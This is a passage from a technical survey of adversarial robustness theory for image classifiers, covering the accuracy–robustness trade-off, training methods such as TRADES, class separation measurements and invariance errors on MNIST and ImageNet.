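All these theorems also depend on how the data are spread out. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) observe that people recognise images quite robustly and infer that natural images must not meet the theorems' assumptions. They use the corrupted-instance definition and ask what the data must look like for a robust classifier to exist.

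They proved that at least one class must have nearly all of its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. Pal and colleagues call such a class "concentrated", which is easy to confuse with concentration of measure. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call it "localized" instead.

Localization is necessary for a robust classifier to exist, but it is not sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore also require that few members of any class lie within twice the perturbation budget of another class's region. A robust classifier then exists. It assigns each class's label to all points within the budget of that class's region, with some adjustment where these enlarged regions overlap.

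The error-region theorems also don't apply when the classes are well separated, because they rely on the space being concentrated. If two classes each have half of the probability and lie far apart, no point in the second is close to the first, so the space is not concentrated. A few mistakes in one class then don't leave points in the other close to an error.

One of their examples uses a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1. The first class lies within 0.1 of a chosen point, packed so densely near it that distances from the point are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere, so nearly all of it is far from the point. A classifier with its boundary at distance 0.1 makes no errors. An attacker who can move each input by up to 0.01 can change the classifier's answer on about a tenth of the first class and almost none of the second, or about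 5% of inputs if the classes are equally common. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee here because it requires a limit on how densely a class is packed.

Pal and colleagues stress that their result doesn't contradict the earlier theorems, which assume more spread-out data. They prove that a robust classifier exists but give no general method for finding one.

### Real images at different resolutions

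Shafahi and colleagues had already found that the number of pixels alone doesn't determine how robust a classifier can be. Enlarging handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels increases the best achievable robustness in proportion to the width of the image. But real high-resolution pictures contain extra detail, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues (2026) started with large images and shrank them.

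They used 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes (VegSeed), 15,000 photographs of 30 kinds of food (Food-30), and 17,411 AI-generated pictures that a model had to trace to one of ten image generators (ResynthDB). They made versions of each picture 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels wide. For each dataset and size, they trained four types of network, once with no defence and once with each of three defences, for a total of 192 networks.

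Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localization by fitting a rotated box around each class and calculating its volume. This requires more images than dimensions, so they used image sizes of only 32 to 96 pixels and created tens of thousands of flipped, cropped and otherwise altered copies per class. For VegSeed, the geometric mean of the box's side lengths fell from about 0.45 at 32 pixels to about 0.05 at 96, on a scale where the full brightness range is 1. The altered copies make the exact volumes uncertain, but the boxes shrank as image size increased in all three collections. The researchers did not test whether the classes were separate.

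With classes this localized, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no useful guarantee. Even for pizza, the least localized class at 64 pixels, their bound stays below zero until the mean squared change per pixel value exceeds about 0.43. Replacing any picture with a uniform grey rectangle changes it by at most 0.25 on the same measure.

The networks were still easy to attack, and more so at higher resolution. The table shows the change needed for a 90% attack success rate against the most robust network at each resolution. The typical change is the square root of the mean squared change, on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

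| Collection | Typical change at 64 pixels | Typical change at 400 pixels | Fall in mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 levels | 1.7 levels | 15-fold |
| Food-30 | 4.5 levels | 1.9 levels | 6-fold |
| ResynthDB | 2.2 levels | 0.5 levels | 22-fold |

These figures measure the change per pixel value. The larger images have 39 times as many pixels, so the total Euclidean distance rose by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.7. So whether high-resolution images are easier to attack depends on the measure, although a viewer is more likely to notice the change per pixel. If enlarging the images had added no detail, the change per pixel needed to fool the best possible classifier would have stayed the same. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the fall in change per pixel comes from geometry, the images or how neural networks work.

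Their remark that the three definitions nearly agree is reasonable for these attacks, since the success rate counts only images that the network first classified correctly, and changing an image by a few brightness levels is unlikely to turn one food into another. The remark doesn't apply to the theorems, because a budget large enough to turn any picture grey can easily allow the true label to change.

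## The claimed conflict between accuracy and robustness

Networks that resist attacks usually make more mistakes on unchanged images than ordinary networks do. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) measured this on CIFAR-10 in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They trained one network normally and others on attacked images, using the method of Mądry and colleagues. The budget in the table is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, on a scale of 256 brightness levels.

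| Budget | Robust accuracy, ordinary network | Robust accuracy, network trained on attacks | Clean accuracy, network trained on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 0.99% | 69.92% | 89.64% |
| 4 levels | 0.08% | 57.79% | 86.54% |
| 8 levels | 0.00% | 41.93% | 79.57% |

The ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 92.20%, so training against changes of 8 levels lowered clean accuracy by almost 13 percentage points. Tsipras and colleagues argued that such a drop may be unavoidable, even with unlimited data. Several groups replied that the corrupted-instance definition creates the conflict, because it requires a model to keep its old answer even where the true label has changed. They are right about the artificial task that Tsipras and colleagues analysed, but their argument explains much less about photographs.

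### One reliable feature and many weak ones

The task has two equally likely labels, +1 and −1. Each input has one reliable feature, which equals the label with probability p and the opposite label otherwise. It also has d weak features, which are random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η times the label. Suppose p is 95%, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. The sign of each weak feature then matches the label only about 51% of the time.

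The average of all 10,000 weak features is far more informative, because averaging cuts the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01. Its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. A classifier that reports this sign is more accurate than one that reports the reliable feature, which is right 95% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06, which is 2η, can shift each weak feature away from the label by the full amount, making the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite label. The averaging classifier is then right only 0.13% of the time. A change of 0.06 can't turn the reliable feature from +1 into −1, so the other classifier's accuracy stays at 95%.

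Tsipras and colleagues proved that every classifier faces this choice. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most

p/(1 − p) × δ,

or 19δ when p is 95%. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

The proof depends on inputs where the reliable feature and the weak ones point to different labels. They disagree on 5% of unchanged inputs, where the reliable feature is wrong, and on 95% of attacked inputs, where it is right. Let q be the share of these cases in which the classifier follows the reliable feature. Doing so adds 5% × q to its error on unchanged inputs and 95% × q to its accuracy under attack. If the error on unchanged inputs is limited to 1%, q can be at most 20%, which gives 19% robust accuracy. The classifier could gain a little more by contradicting both kinds of feature when they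 agree, since both sometimes point to the wrong label after the attack, but it would lose far more accuracy on unchanged inputs than it gained under attack.

### The best guess after the attack

The proof compares the prediction on the attacked input with the original input's label, following the corrupted-instance definition. The error-region definition requires a true label for the attacked input, but in this setting the features never determine the label with certainty. In such cases, theorists usually treat the Bayes classifier's prediction as the true label. The Bayes classifier gives every input its most probable label, so no classifier has a lower ordinary error rate.

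For example, the attack could take an input whose label and reliable feature are both +1 and move the average of its weak features from 0.03 to −0.03. In an unaltered input with these new values, the reliable feature alone would give odds of 19 to 1 for +1, while the weak features alone would give odds of about 66 million to 1 for −1. The combined odds would be about 3.5 million to 1 for −1. The Bayes classifier therefore changes its prediction to −1, which would almost certainly be right for an unaltered input with these features.

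| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Flip rate | Robust accuracy | Error-region risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 99.9% | 99% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Reliable feature only | 95% | 0% | 95% | 99% |

As with the two-bit strings, which classifier is better depends on the definition. Under the error-region definition, accuracy and robustness do not conflict in this task, because the Bayes classifier has both the highest clean accuracy and the lowest adversarial risk.

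The best guess changes if someone knows that an attacker has altered the input and still wants the original label. If the attacker always moved the weak features by 0.06, a defender could just read them in reverse. A cleverer attacker moves them by only 0.03, so that they average zero whatever the label was. They then carry no information, and no classifier can exceed the 95% accuracy that the reliable feature provides. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* gives the general theorem that the lowest corrupted-instance risk any classifier can achieve equals the highest error rate an attacker can force on a Bayes classifier built for the attacked data. In this task both are 5%.

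Accuracy and robustness conflict for a forecaster with a tampered river gauge, who needs the label for the original reading, but not for someone who has to label the altered input as it is.

### Splitting the error in two

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separated the part of the corrupted-instance risk that comes from ordinary mistakes. A model can fail on an input x with label y in two ways. Either it labels x wrongly, or it labels x correctly and some x' within the budget gets a different answer. No input belongs to both groups, so

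robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the ordinary error rate. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the model labels correctly but that lie within the budget of its decision boundary, where its answer changes. Since the model's original answer on these inputs equals y, any change in its prediction gives a wrong label. For the 100 test images used earlier, natural error and boundary error are each 20%, which add up to the corrupted-instance risk of 40%.

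"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" illustrates the conflict with a line on which the label alternates between positive and negative over stretches as long as the perturbation budget. A perfect classifier has a natural error of 0 and a boundary error of 100%, since every point is within reach of the next stretch. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error of 50% and a boundary error of 0. Its robust error, the sum of the two, is therefore lower than the perfect classifier's (50% against 100%), although its error-region risk is 100% and the perfect classifier's is 0.

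The split led Zhang and colleagues to a training method called TRADES. For each image, it minimises

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × the largest L(f(x), f(x')) within the budget,

where f(x) is the model's vector of class scores and L measures how far apart its two arguments are. The first term pulls the answer on the original image towards the label. The second contains no label, and pulls the answers on x and x' towards each other. The number 1/λ sets how much this consistency counts.

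In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the algorithm first added a little random noise to each image, because the difference between the two outputs has zero slope when x' equals x. It then took ten small steps, each in the direction that most increased that difference, while keeping x' within the budget. Finally, it adjusted the network to reduce the sum of the two terms.

The second term is broader than the boundary error it replaces, because it also covers images the model misclassifies. Suppose the model labels a photograph of a cat as a dog. The first term pulls the prediction on the original towards "cat", while the second pulls the prediction on the attacked version towards "dog". The loss of Mądry and colleagues would instead compare the prediction on the attacked version directly with "cat". Because the second term needs no label, TRADES can also use unlabelled images, and other methods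 extend this idea by training on a model's own predictions.

The first term is needed because a model that always gives the same label is perfectly consistent. For the same reason, *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) doesn't count consistency alone as robustness. Zhang and colleagues varied the weight on consistency for a network on CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8 levels. The boundary error in this table is the robust error minus the natural error.

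| Weight on consistency (1/λ) | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.7% | 64.8% | 73.5% |
| 1 | 13.0% | 42.3% | 55.3% |
| 5 | 18.3% | 31.1% | 49.4% |

Increasing the weight on consistency roughly halved the boundary error and doubled the natural error. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the same increase raised natural error only from 0.6% to 0.8% and lowered robust error from 8.9% to about 4.4%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that natural error rose less on MNIST because the task is easier.

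### Definitions that remove the conflict

Suggala and colleagues blamed the conflict on the definition of adversarial risk. Their hybrid definition takes the true labels from a reference classifier and ignores changes that alter those labels. They proved that if the reference is the Bayes classifier, then any classifier that minimises ordinary risk plus any multiple of this adversarial risk is also a Bayes classifier. The Bayes classifier already has the lowest ordinary risk, and its adversarial risk is zero because its own predictions are the true labels and the definition ignores changes that alter them. Minimising one risk therefore doesn't require accepting more of the other.

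They also worked out when the older definition makes robustness conflict with accuracy. If a Bayes classifier keeps its label throughout the ball around almost every input, minimising the usual robust loss still gives a Bayes classifier. If no Bayes classifier does this, and robustness gets enough weight, the minimiser is less accurate than a Bayes classifier. They illustrated this with two squares of data, 2 units wide and 2 units apart, in which the more common label made up 70% of the points. Robust training reached the lowest possible error of 30% for budgets of up to 1 unit, but the error could rise with larger budgets.

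Under the new definition, both classifiers have an adversarial risk of zero on the task of Tsipras and colleagues, so the Bayes classifier is better because it is more accurate. But the attacker can still reverse its answer on 99% of inputs, so the new definition doesn't help someone who needs the original label.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find a good classifier. Suggala and colleagues give examples in which a classifier has ordinary error within 2 percentage points of the minimum but adversarial risk, under their own definition, of at least 95%. In another example, several classifiers have the lowest possible ordinary error, and standard training very probably finds one that is just as fragile. Training against attacks can therefore still be necessary. The conflict also returns if the reference classifier makes mistakes, as human labellers do. With enough weight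 on robustness, the model copies the reference classifier instead of giving the most probable label.

In *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Chowdhury and Urner (2022) let the budget vary with the distance to the Bayes classifier's boundary. They had proposed this compromise in an earlier version of the paper, *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, where they also measured how much of the data lies near that boundary. If at most 1% of inputs lie within a given distance of the boundary and that distance is used as the budget, the Bayes classifier's robust error is within one percentage point of the lowest possible robust error, and the most robust classifier's ordinary error is within one point of the lowest possible ordinary error. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, over 99% of inputs lie within 0.06 of the boundary, so the guarantee is useless there. Chowdhury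 and Urner also constructed data for which a budget only slightly too large makes the most accurate classifier and the most robust one disagree on half of all inputs.

A single budget can also be too small for some points. One of their examples has four points, and the correct label depends on whether a point's height is above 1. The points on the left are at heights 0.9 and 1.1, and those on the right are at 0.9 and 2. A flat boundary at height 1 satisfies a budget of 0.1, the largest that the left pair allows, but on the right it passes needlessly close to the lower point. Their training method surrounds each labelled example with a ball whose radius is at most half the distance to the nearest example with a different label. The radius can therefore be up to 0.1 on the left and 0.55 on the right, and balls with different labels never overlap. They proved that a nearest-neighbour classifier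 trained on points from these balls still approaches perfect accuracy as the amount of data grows, provided that the input determines the label.

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, changed the target of training instead. Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 90% for an input x and 60% for a nearby input x'. The usual robust loss pulls the model's predicted probability for x' towards 90%, so a model that reproduced the true probabilities everywhere would not minimise the loss. Their loss, SCORE, compares the prediction for x' with the true 60%, so a model that outputs the true probabilities has a loss of zero.

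Nobody knows the true probabilities for photographs, so Pang and colleagues needed a substitute. Let M be the usual robust loss, S the new one, and C the average, over all inputs, of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. If the loss uses a proper distance between probabilities, the triangle inequality gives

|M − C| ≤ S ≤ M + C.

Reducing M therefore lowers the upper bound on S. But once M falls below C, reducing it further raises the lower bound, because the model is then smoother than the true function. In a one-dimensional example where C was about 0.12, S began to rise when M fell to roughly that value.

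Their practical method replaces the usual measure of difference between probabilities with a squared error. Combined with a cap on the loss for individual images, this change raised a small TRADES network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.47% to 83.75% and its robust accuracy from 49.14% to 49.57%, with a budget of 8 levels. The gains are modest, and because C is unknown for real images, the new loss function might help for reasons unrelated to the theory.

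Pang and colleagues keep the usual test and consider it sound. They assume that the most probable label stays the same within the budget even if its probability changes, so the corrupted-instance and error-region scores are equal. They blame the training loss, which requires constant probabilities although constant labels would be enough.

### The distance between classes

All these arguments depend on whether labels change within the budgets that experimenters use. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog (2022) state that, under the corrupted-instance definition, a classifier can have zero risk only if the classes are at least twice the budget apart. Otherwise, the balls around two differently labelled inputs can overlap.

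In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) used four image collections to measure the distance from every training image, and from every test image, to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances they found, measured as the largest difference in any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains animal photographs grouped into broad classes.

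| Collection | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

Every distance is more than twice the budget. Yang and colleagues had to leave out a few images to get these figures, including one SVHN image that appears twice with different labels.

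They then proved that if classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to changes of up to r. This classifier gives each image the label of the nearest class. An attacked image is at most r from its own class and at least r from every other, so its label doesn't change, except perhaps in an exact tie. They concluded that the conflict is not intrinsic to image classification. The artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't meet the separation condition, because its weak features can take any value under either label.

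However, the measurement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a sample from that artificial task would pass the same test. Among 50,000 sampled inputs with 10,000 weak features each, even the closest pair with different labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, while the budget is only 0.06. In high dimensions, random variation alone keeps sampled points far apart. A classifier could correctly label every point in the ball around each sampled input and still fail on new inputs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns all possible images, while their measurements cover only the collected ones. They argue that images close to another class must be rare because none appeared in the test sets.

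Human perception gives their conclusion better support. A change of 8 brightness levels rarely makes a picture of a cat look like a dog, although only human relabelling of the perturbed images can confirm this. Suggala and colleagues cite a user study which suggests that labels in CIFAR-10 can change at a budget of 0.1, about three times the usual one. If labels stay fixed at the usual budget, the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree there, so switching between them would not change the robust accuracies of Tsipras and colleagues.

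Changing the definition of robustness doesn't change a given model's clean accuracy, either. The drop from 92% to 80% was measured on unchanged images, so scoring attacks differently can't reverse it. A new definition can help only by leading to a different training method, as it did for Pang and colleagues.

Tsipras and colleagues' explanation may still apply to photographs. Images could contain faint patterns that help predict the label but that people don't notice, and robust training would stop a network from using them. They write that networks may in practice depend on such patterns even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. A person and a Bayes classifier that uses these patterns could then disagree about an attacked image, and "the true label" would depend on which of them is the reference.

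### Limited data

Yang and colleagues looked for the cause in training and found that networks performed much better on their training images than on new ones. A CIFAR-10 network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method had a clean accuracy of 99.8% and a robust accuracy of 93% on its training images, but only 83.5% and 43.5% on test images. The network was therefore both accurate and robust on the training images, but neither property carried over fully to new ones.

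Raghunathan and colleagues had earlier constructed an artificial problem in which robust training overfits in this way. They also proposed robust self-training to reduce the conflict. Yang and colleagues tested a version that used only labelled images. Its clean accuracy was 84% to 85% and its robust accuracy was 40% to 42%, depending on the settings, so it didn't close the gap.

Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, worked better. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of one TRADES network from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. An ordinary network with dropout had 96.66% clean accuracy, so a gap of about 2.6 percentage points remained. On CIFAR-10, the gains were smaller, and robust accuracy fell slightly for the method of Mądry and colleagues.

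More training images should also help if limited data cause the problem. Pang and colleagues list published results for one large type of network on CIFAR-10, tested with a budget of 8 levels and the same suite of attacks.

| Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million generated images | 86.94% | 63.58% |
| 100 million generated images | 88.74% | 66.10% |

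The accuracy and robustness scores rise together, which would be surprising if improving one necessarily reduced the other. The networks trained on more images also trained for longer, so the extra images may not explain all of the improvement.

The experiments in which Tsipras and colleagues varied the size of the training set are evidence against this explanation. With few examples, robust training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. The benefit shrank as they added examples, and with the full training sets robust training reduced clean accuracy. Ordinary networks had evidently gained more from the added data. These results don't refute the explanation, because robust training may need far more data than these datasets contain, but they show that a moderate increase in data can widen the gap in clean accuracy. Pang and colleagues also expect a conflict to remain whenever data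 are limited, even with their loss.

The size of the budget matters at least as much. In *Just Avoid Robust Inaccuracy*, Merkli et al. (2022) raised a CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy against changes of a single brightness level from 26.2% to 87.8%, while its clean accuracy rose slightly, from 97.8% to 98.0%. They rewarded stable correct answers and also penalised "robust inaccuracy", where the model is stable but wrong, which the flip rate ignores. The model then tends to be stable only where it is right, so they could have it abstain when its answer was unstable, and they used this to combine several models. A budget of one level is much easier than the usual eight, so their result doesn't show that the conflict disappears at eight.

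In 2026, networks trained on attacked images still had lower clean accuracy at a more demanding attack budget. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, report a clean accuracy of 87.19% and a robust accuracy of 51.80% for a CIFAR-10 network trained this way. Its clean accuracy is 5 points below that of the ordinary network trained by Tsipras and colleagues and 8 points below that of one trained by Zhang and colleagues, although the networks differ in design.

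Lee and colleagues trace part of the problem to training images that are hard to learn, either because they are atypical of their class or because their labels are wrong. During robust training, the network learned these images only by memorising them. When its robust accuracy on the 10,000 hardest images began to rise, its robust accuracy on test images fell rapidly. Removing hard images from training improved robustness, and so did keeping them but making the target label less certain for harder images. A wrong label does extra damage under the corrupted-instance definition, because the network has to give the wrong answer throughout the ball around the image, not just on the image.

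## Handwritten digits that are certified robust and wrong

A correct training label can also make a robust model give wrong answers, if the ball around the image is large enough to contain inputs from another class. Suppose someone alters a handwritten 3 until people read it as a 5, and the model still answers 3. This is an invariance error. Formally, an altered input x' within the budget is an invariance error if

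h(x) = c(x), h(x') = h(x) and c(x') ≠ c(x).

The definition comes from *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), which also requires that x' still has a recognisable label, so an illegible scribble doesn't count. These errors are adversarial examples under only one of the three definitions, the error-region definition.

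### Images with identical scores

The idea came from *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018). The researchers built a network that can be run in reverse. It converts an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers without losing any information, then uses some of these numbers as class scores and ignores the rest. The researchers combined the class scores of one image with the ignored numbers of another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second but had exactly the same scores as the first for all 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a collection of photographs. A similar attack worked on an ordinary network.

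They blamed the usual training loss, which doesn't reward a network for using more evidence than it needs to predict the training labels. Their alternative loss also removes class information from the ignored numbers.

Jacobsen and colleagues set no limit on the size of the change. Tramèr and colleagues added one because the task is trivial without it. An attacker could otherwise replace an image of an 8 with any unaltered image of another digit that the model misreads as an 8.

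### Why no single budget works

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human judgement if every image is closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different label. The usual distances are not aligned. In one example, replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 19, while random noise of the same size is almost invisible.

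If alignment fails for an image x, some other image with the same label is at least as far from x as the nearest image with a different true label, which is at distance ε*. If the budget is below ε*, robustness around x doesn't protect the same-label image, and the model may misclassify it. If the budget is above ε*, the image with the different label falls within it, and a model that is robust around x must make an invariance error there.

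The argument is stronger for large budgets, which make an error certain, than for small ones, which only leave an error possible. A perfect classifier would make neither error, so the conflict is between two things a fixed budget is supposed to achieve. It doesn't prove that every model must fail in one of these ways.

An aligned distance would remove the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task. With an aligned distance and one labelled example of each digit, a program could correctly label any image by finding the nearest example, which would always be of the same digit. Conversely, a perfect classifier provides an aligned distance that is 0 between images with the same label and 1 between all others.

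However, this lemma sets a much higher standard than truth proximity, which only requires a budget too small to change any true label. Such a budget can exist even when the distance is misaligned.

### Altering the digits

The experiments used MNIST, whose images are 28 by 28 pixels and show white digits on black. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.4 can lighten the background to 0.4 and darken the strokes to 0.6.

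For each of 100 test images, a program searched rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training images of other digits for a close match. It then moved every pixel of the test image towards the match by at most the budget. Another version limited the number of changed pixels instead. It grouped the differences between the two images into clusters, tried combinations of clusters, and used a generative model to pick one that looked like the new digit. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand, using an image editor that enforced the budget.

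Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw it gave the digit the same new label. Everyone agreed on the label for 98 out of 100 unaltered digits.

| Largest change per pixel | New label, altered by program | New label, altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The version that limited the number of changed pixels succeeded on 55% of digits, and its successful alterations changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

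These results also confirm that distances between collected images are a poor guide to where true labels change. More than a fifth of the digits changed their true label at a budget of 0.3, although the distances Yang and colleagues measured on MNIST would suggest that budgets up to about 0.37 are safe.

### A correct proof and the wrong digit

Tramèr and colleagues tested a certified network from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019). The certificate is a proof that, on at least 87% of MNIST test images, the network gives the original image's true label under every change of up to 0.4 per pixel.

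On the 100 digits that the program altered within this budget, the network's answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's new labels only 63% of the time (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 digits altered by hand, they matched people's labels 12% of the time. The error rates against people's labels, 37% and 88%, equal the shares of digits that people relabelled, as one would expect if the alterations didn't change the network's answers.

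The proof is still correct. It compares the network's output throughout the ball with c(x), the label of the original image, and doesn't use c(x'). The 96% agreement with the original labels is consistent with the guarantee of at least 87%.

Wherever the certificate holds, any permitted change that alters a digit's true label must cause an invariance error, because the network keeps its original answer, which is now wrong. If people can give 88% of digits a new label within the budget, and the certificate covers 87% of digits, then at least 75% of digits are in both groups. Any model with the same certificate, however it was trained, would therefore have an error-region risk of at least 75%, assuming that the 50 hand-altered digits are representative.

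A network can ignore changes that people notice because most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white. A change of up to 0.4 leaves black pixels below half brightness and white pixels above it, so rounding every pixel to black or white recovers most of the original image. If a bank wanted to know which digit was on a cheque before someone tampered with the scan, the certified network's answer would be the useful one. Tramèr and colleagues judge the answer as a description of the altered image, and it is wrong only in that sense.

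### Undefended and robust models compared

Tramèr and colleagues gave the same altered digits to several other models. One was an undefended network, and another had been trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues on attacks with a budget of 0.3. A third, ABS, compares each image with what it has learned about how each digit looks, and Binary-ABS does the same after rounding the pixels to black or white. The last two columns cover only program-altered digits that people had relabelled.

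| Model | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Agreement with new labels at 0.3 | Agreement with new labels at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 51% |
| Trained on attacks | 92% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 8% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 18% |

The robust models' low agreement with people at 0.3 is partly built into the test, since a model that keeps its original prediction must disagree with people who have changed their label. The difference between 33% and 0% is also only seven digits, because people relabelled 21 digits at this budget. ABS doesn't fit the pattern well, because it is barely more robust than the undefended network at 0.3 but agrees with people less often.

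Better evidence comes from a more controlled experiment, in which Tramèr and colleagues trained the same type of network with budgets from 0 to 0.4. The networks agreed with people less often as the budget rose. A network trained at 0.2 had little protection beyond that budget, with only 6% robust accuracy against attacks at 0.3. But its unwanted invariance did extend beyond the budget, since it agreed with people less often than an undefended network did on digits altered by 0.3 or more.

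The undefended network is still no safer, because an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can make it misclassify practically any digit, usually without changing which digit people see. Error-region risk counts those mistakes as well as invariance errors, so it is close to 100% for the undefended network too.

Ordinary test scores don't reveal invariance errors because the test images come from the same tidy collection as the training images. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial task. One feature, equal to +½ or −½, determines the true label. A second feature, equal to +1 or −1, almost always has the same sign as the first in the collected data. A model that uses only the second feature has nearly perfect robust accuracy against changes of up to 0.99. But an attacker can reverse the true label of any input by changing the first feature by slightly more than ½, without changing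 the model's answer.

In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may be a feature of this kind. It helps identify an 8 in this dataset and remains useful after changes of up to 0.4, although it is probably little help in identifying 8s elsewhere. Training on rotated and shifted digits made robust models agree with people more often, but models trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

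### Graphs and photographs

Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only image collection on which researchers had managed to train models that withstand such large changes. A budget of 0.4 is about 100 of the 256 brightness levels, while the usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about photographs at standard budgets. Its most striking result also depends on 50 digits that one person altered.

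Later work found the same kind of error in graph neural networks, which classify the members of a network using their features and links. People can't easily see whether a changed link alters a member's true class, so Gosch, Sturm and colleagues generated artificial graphs from a known rule in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) and took the most probable class under that rule as the truth. For one model, 30.3% of the robustness measured in the usual way lay beyond the point where the true class had changed. With a stronger attack, the share was 11.4%, so weak attacks can exaggerate the problem. The results depend on the artificial rule rather than on human labellers.

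There is good evidence that the true labels of photographs can change within fairly large budgets. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used robust networks to design changes to animal pictures and asked people to choose among nine animal categories. At a Euclidean budget of 30, which allows a typical change of about 20 brightness levels per colour value, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. Changes of the same size designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people's answers.

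That budget is ten times the one used to train the most effective of these networks. Similar networks also changed their answers, after changes to the picture about half as large as those needed to change people's answers. The experiment therefore shows a failure of truth proximity rather than invariance errors. A model that kept its answer throughout a ball of that size would make invariance errors on most pictures.

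Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, found invariance errors on ImageNet photographs without limiting how much the image could change. Their algorithm moves one photograph towards another in small steps, each chosen to keep the network's confidence in the original class high. It turned a goose into what looks like a Scottish terrier while the network still classified it as a goose. They also mixed the starting photographs with pairs of these end images. On the mixtures, a robust ResNet-50 had an average confidence of 83% in the original class, compared with 56% for an ordinary one. For DeiT, another type of network, the ordinary version had the higher average confidence, so robust training doesn't always increase this invariance.

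Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, asked whether robust networks divide images into classes as people do. They generated 1,008 images on which two of four robust networks gave different answers, and had 60 people choose between the two labels. The networks' average agreement with people had to be about 50%, because every choice that matched one network contradicted the other. But each individual network also agreed with people about half the time, and none did clearly better than the rest.

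Results for 17 other robust networks are easier to interpret. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robustness scores did not agree with people more often. These results are evidence against using a robust network's answers in place of human labels, but they don't measure invariance errors within a perturbation budget, because the images were not small changes to photographs.

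### Training when the label can change

The most direct remedy is to train on altered inputs with their new labels. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) had ten people label 500 digits altered by Tramèr and colleagues' program, and tested their networks on digits altered by hand.

| Training | Accuracy under ordinary attacks | Accuracy on hand-altered digits |
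|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| On ordinary attacks | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| On ordinary attacks and altered digits together | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Combined training recovered over half of the lost accuracy on the hand-altered digits but lowered accuracy under ordinary attacks by about 10 percentage points. The recovery depended on the human labels. When Rauter and colleagues instead used the labels the program had intended, further training reduced an ordinary network's clean accuracy from 99.9% to 7.9%. Many of the alterations had evidently not produced the intended digit.

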